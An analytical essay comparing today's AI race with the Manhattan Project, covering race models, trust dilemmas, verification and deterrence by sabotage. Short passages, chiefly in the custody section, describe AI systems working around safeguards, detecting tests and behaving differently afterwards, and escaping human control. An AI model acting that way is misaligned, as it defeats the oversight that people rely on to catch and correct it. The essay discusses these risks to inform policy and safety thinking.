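In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project for the reasons its physicists kept going. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the project, decided in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable" and started taking sleeping pills. A year earlier, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had written that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might be unable to use it, but also that Germany might be building one and the best reply would be a counter-threat with the same weapon. Tallarita thinks that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody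 will very probably build it for some of the same reasons.

The physicists were probably right that somebody would build a bomb eventually, but wrong to think that Germany was about to. The case for inevitability is stronger for AI in one respect, because physicists had to persuade a government to pay for the bomb, whereas companies can sell AI at every stage and would keep improving it without military encouragement. But the most capable models need huge data centres full of advanced chips, many of them from Taiwan, so a few governments could slow progress if they agreed to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this would work for ever, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. As with the bomb, confidence that superintelligence will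 eventually be built is little help in predicting when, and a delay of some years could be very valuable.

The premise of a worse rival is harder to judge. Belfield's lessons for AI experts in *Are you really in a race?* are to make sure they are in one, to be careful when people emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their power too easily. He fears that well-meaning AI researchers will come to believe that a dangerous opponent has a better than 10 percent chance of building general AI first. They might then press for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he puts at about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not racing, they would only have brought the danger forward. The mood reminds him of Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of RAND in the 1950s, where the two youngest analysts in the department did not join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect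 it.

Companies are certainly racing each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. A race between countries is much less certain. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI today, and they note that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. The American government has also let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to China, which would be an odd choice if the two countries were racing.

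This evidence concerns intentions, which can change. When the German Army considered the bomb in 1941, it would have needed at least three years to build one, even if it had decided to race. Chinese AI developers are much closer behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Learning that China is not racing today would therefore be less reassuring than learning in 1942 that Germany had given up.

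### What a leader could do with its lead

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, about 16 times as long as the three-month gap that Raschka measured. The leading AI companies are probably further ahead than his figure suggests, because they do not release all their models, and AI research now moves so fast that three months may matter more than it sounds. But AI is far easier to copy than the bomb was. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the finished product and can run as many copies as their chips allow. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A developer who put off safety work until just before the last step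 would then have little time to do it.

A leader in AI might also have less reason for restraint than Truman did. The United States held back between 1945 and 1947 largely because it had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union and would have lost Western Europe by trying. Many people want to build superintelligence first because they think it would remove such obstacles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The American advantage in the late 1940s was not decisive, so the restraint of that period is poor evidence of how a government with a decisive advantage would behave.

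The leading country's own citizens would also have something to fear. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The company heads' decisions could also harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through others' misuse of the models. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to overpower other countries' armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup far more likely. By contrast, a general who seized an atomic bomb in 1946 could hardly have used it to govern, even though he could have destroyed a city.

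### Learning from a disaster

Several studies in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about the risks of AI with the world's response to Hiroshima. Warnings alone have never produced a response like that. Tallarita cites the chemist Frederick Soddy, who told an audience in 1904 that whoever tapped the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, though he did not think this likely to happen. Tallarita admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 but has not meaningfully changed his life because of it.

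AI has had smaller demonstrations of its dangers than the atomic bomb had. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the heads of several leading companies agreed that progress should slow down, which suggests that an incident without deaths can have some effect. But people can interpret such incidents in opposite ways, as they did the nuclear false alarms.

No one could safely stage an AI disaster large enough to teach the lesson that Hiroshima did. After Hiroshima, everyone could see what one bomb did, and governments could still decide what to do about the next one. An AI that escaped all human control would also be a convincing demonstration, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people could not then go back to a safer arrangement. An AI disaster would have Hiroshima's effect only if it were frightening enough to change policy and small enough to recover from, and we have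 no reason to expect one that meets both conditions.

### Keeping control of something that can act

The greatest difference concerns custody, because a nuclear weapon can go off by accident but cannot plan to get around its safeguards. The accident at Goldsboro left only one of a bomb's four safety devices to prevent it from detonating. An AI system pursuing a goal its makers had not intended might work out which safeguard remained and look for a way around it.

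AI is harder to test than the components of a bomb. Sandia's engineers could burn circuit boards and learn from the result, because a switch behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They also note that training rewards a model for its behaviour but leaves its makers largely ignorant of the reasons for it. Models with many different goals could all behave well in a test and then behave very differently afterwards.

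AI has no equivalent of storing a bomb's nuclear core apart from its explosives. The Air Force gave up little by storing bombs this way in peacetime, but a company earns nothing from a model it keeps switched off.

Manhattan Project scientists, like Heisenberg, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable. Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay near Compton's limit, but expect that governments in a race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough because Hubinger's estimate covers all developers over a decade, while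 Compton was judging one test. Compton's limit could also be checked with calculations from known physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung object that calls for a Manhattan Project for alignment treat it as mainly a technical problem, one that scientists can define clearly and will one day have solved. Any of these assumptions may be false, and believing them could lead people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. The Trinity test showed within seconds that the bomb worked. Researchers who announced that they had aligned a superintelligence would have no such proof, and a government in a hurry might take their word for it.

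### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead developers to skimp on safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

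A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

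s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the ablest team wins and takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead in ability over the next team, divided by e, again up to 1. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
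| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams greatly reduces the risk, and additional teams increase it. Knowing rivals' abilities also raises the risk in all four cases, because a team that knows its rival is close behind could lose its lead by being careful. If two teams' abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is a third, so when enmity (e) is 1, the winner takes an average of a third of the possible precautions.

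These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they bear on the companies' version of the "better us first" argument. When e is 1 and nobody knows anyone's ability, adding a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. The founders of a safety-minded company could fairly reply that all teams in the model are equally willing to cut corners, whereas theirs is less willing. But with these numbers, a team that insisted on complete safety would score at most 0 and could not beat a rival that took no precautions.

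The model also provides the best case for trying to get far ahead. In it, a leader with a known lead of 0.8 would take 80 percent of the possible precautions even at full enmity. This is close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would let the Americans get that far ahead without attacking and that Washington would then care enough about safety to use the lead for it. The Cold War partly supports the second doubt, since the United States did not use its large lead in the 1950s to keep its armed bombers off alert. But it did not know how far ahead it was.

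The finding about knowledge is compatible with Belfield's view that information about a rival is very valuable, because he wants to know whether there is a rival at all. A single team in this model takes full precautions because it has nobody to beat. A team that learned it had no rival would therefore reduce the chance of disaster to zero, compared with 50 percent for two racing teams when e is 1. Learning that a real race is close raises the risk.

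Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down in the race, although in practice customers may prefer a safer product, and an accident short of catastrophe can make every developer more careful. It is too optimistic in assuming that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, even a developer with no rivals would run a large risk.

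### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the national argument count against it. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would see a successful American project as a threat to its survival. It might keep pace by stealing the research, but if its spies could not get at it, China would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. The assumption of a decisive advantage also implies a greater risk of losing control, because a superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast to leave every other army and AI system behind, and its makers would have very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

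They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the security dilemma. Their illustrative values for country A are these:

| Outcome | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 10 |
| Only A races | 2 |
| Both race | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 |

If p is again the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 1 + p. Holding back is better for A whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so inspectors would not have to be nearly perfect.

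This result depends on scoring a win in the race at 2, which makes winning almost as bad as losing. A government that felt sure of controlling superintelligence might score winning at 9 and would then hold back only if p were above 50 percent. If it scored winning above 10, it would race however much it trusted the other side. The governments most likely to race are therefore those least worried about losing control, whether or not they are right.

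Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if the true chance of a Chinese superintelligence were 5 percent, the Americans would have doubled the danger. Belfield wants them to check for this kind of mistake.

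A country that holds back must also be able to prove it. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a ban in 1972. Belfield recounts that the Soviet Union assumed the Americans would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history partly for that reason. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see, and because they expect such a project to look different from civilian AI. The second reason has weakened, since the companies trying to build superintelligence develop it from the same models they sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

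### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they say satellites could easily observe and rivals could attack. But they think nuclear history offers something better than a race. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War:

1. A country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of it or not.
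2. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project if they can.
3. They probably can. Hackers or bribed employees could spoil the training, and above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building underground takes several years longer.
4. Knowing this, no country makes a bid for dominance.

The sabotage of rival AI projects described in *Superintelligence Strategy* would start with spying and secret tampering, and move on to open cyberattacks and then missiles only if milder measures failed. To keep this from escalating into war, the paper recommends that countries state in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services are what they seem. It expects the resulting standoff to delay superintelligence and give governments a reason to agree on verification.

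The proposal accounts for the danger of a race and does not require anyone to trust a rival. But it is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with a second-strike capability can wait until bombs have exploded on its territory before it retaliates. If superintelligence really were decisive, a country that waited until its rival had built it would be unable to respond, so it would have to attack earlier, based on an estimate of how close the rival was. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. NORAD officers in 1979 could check a false warning against radars and satellites within minutes, but nobody has a comparable way to check a report that a foreign laboratory is a month from superintelligence.

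It is also unclear whether the threat would be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing, at least until the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The nuclear record supports this view. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme or, later, China's. Sabotage and air strikes did hit Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

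Both this proposal and the national case for racing assume that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines at sea or shooting down every missile. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to get past a nuclear state's countermeasures. If he is right, a country that came second could still deter an attack, and it would have much less reason to race or to bomb anyone's data centres. It would still be in danger if the winner lost control of its superintelligence.
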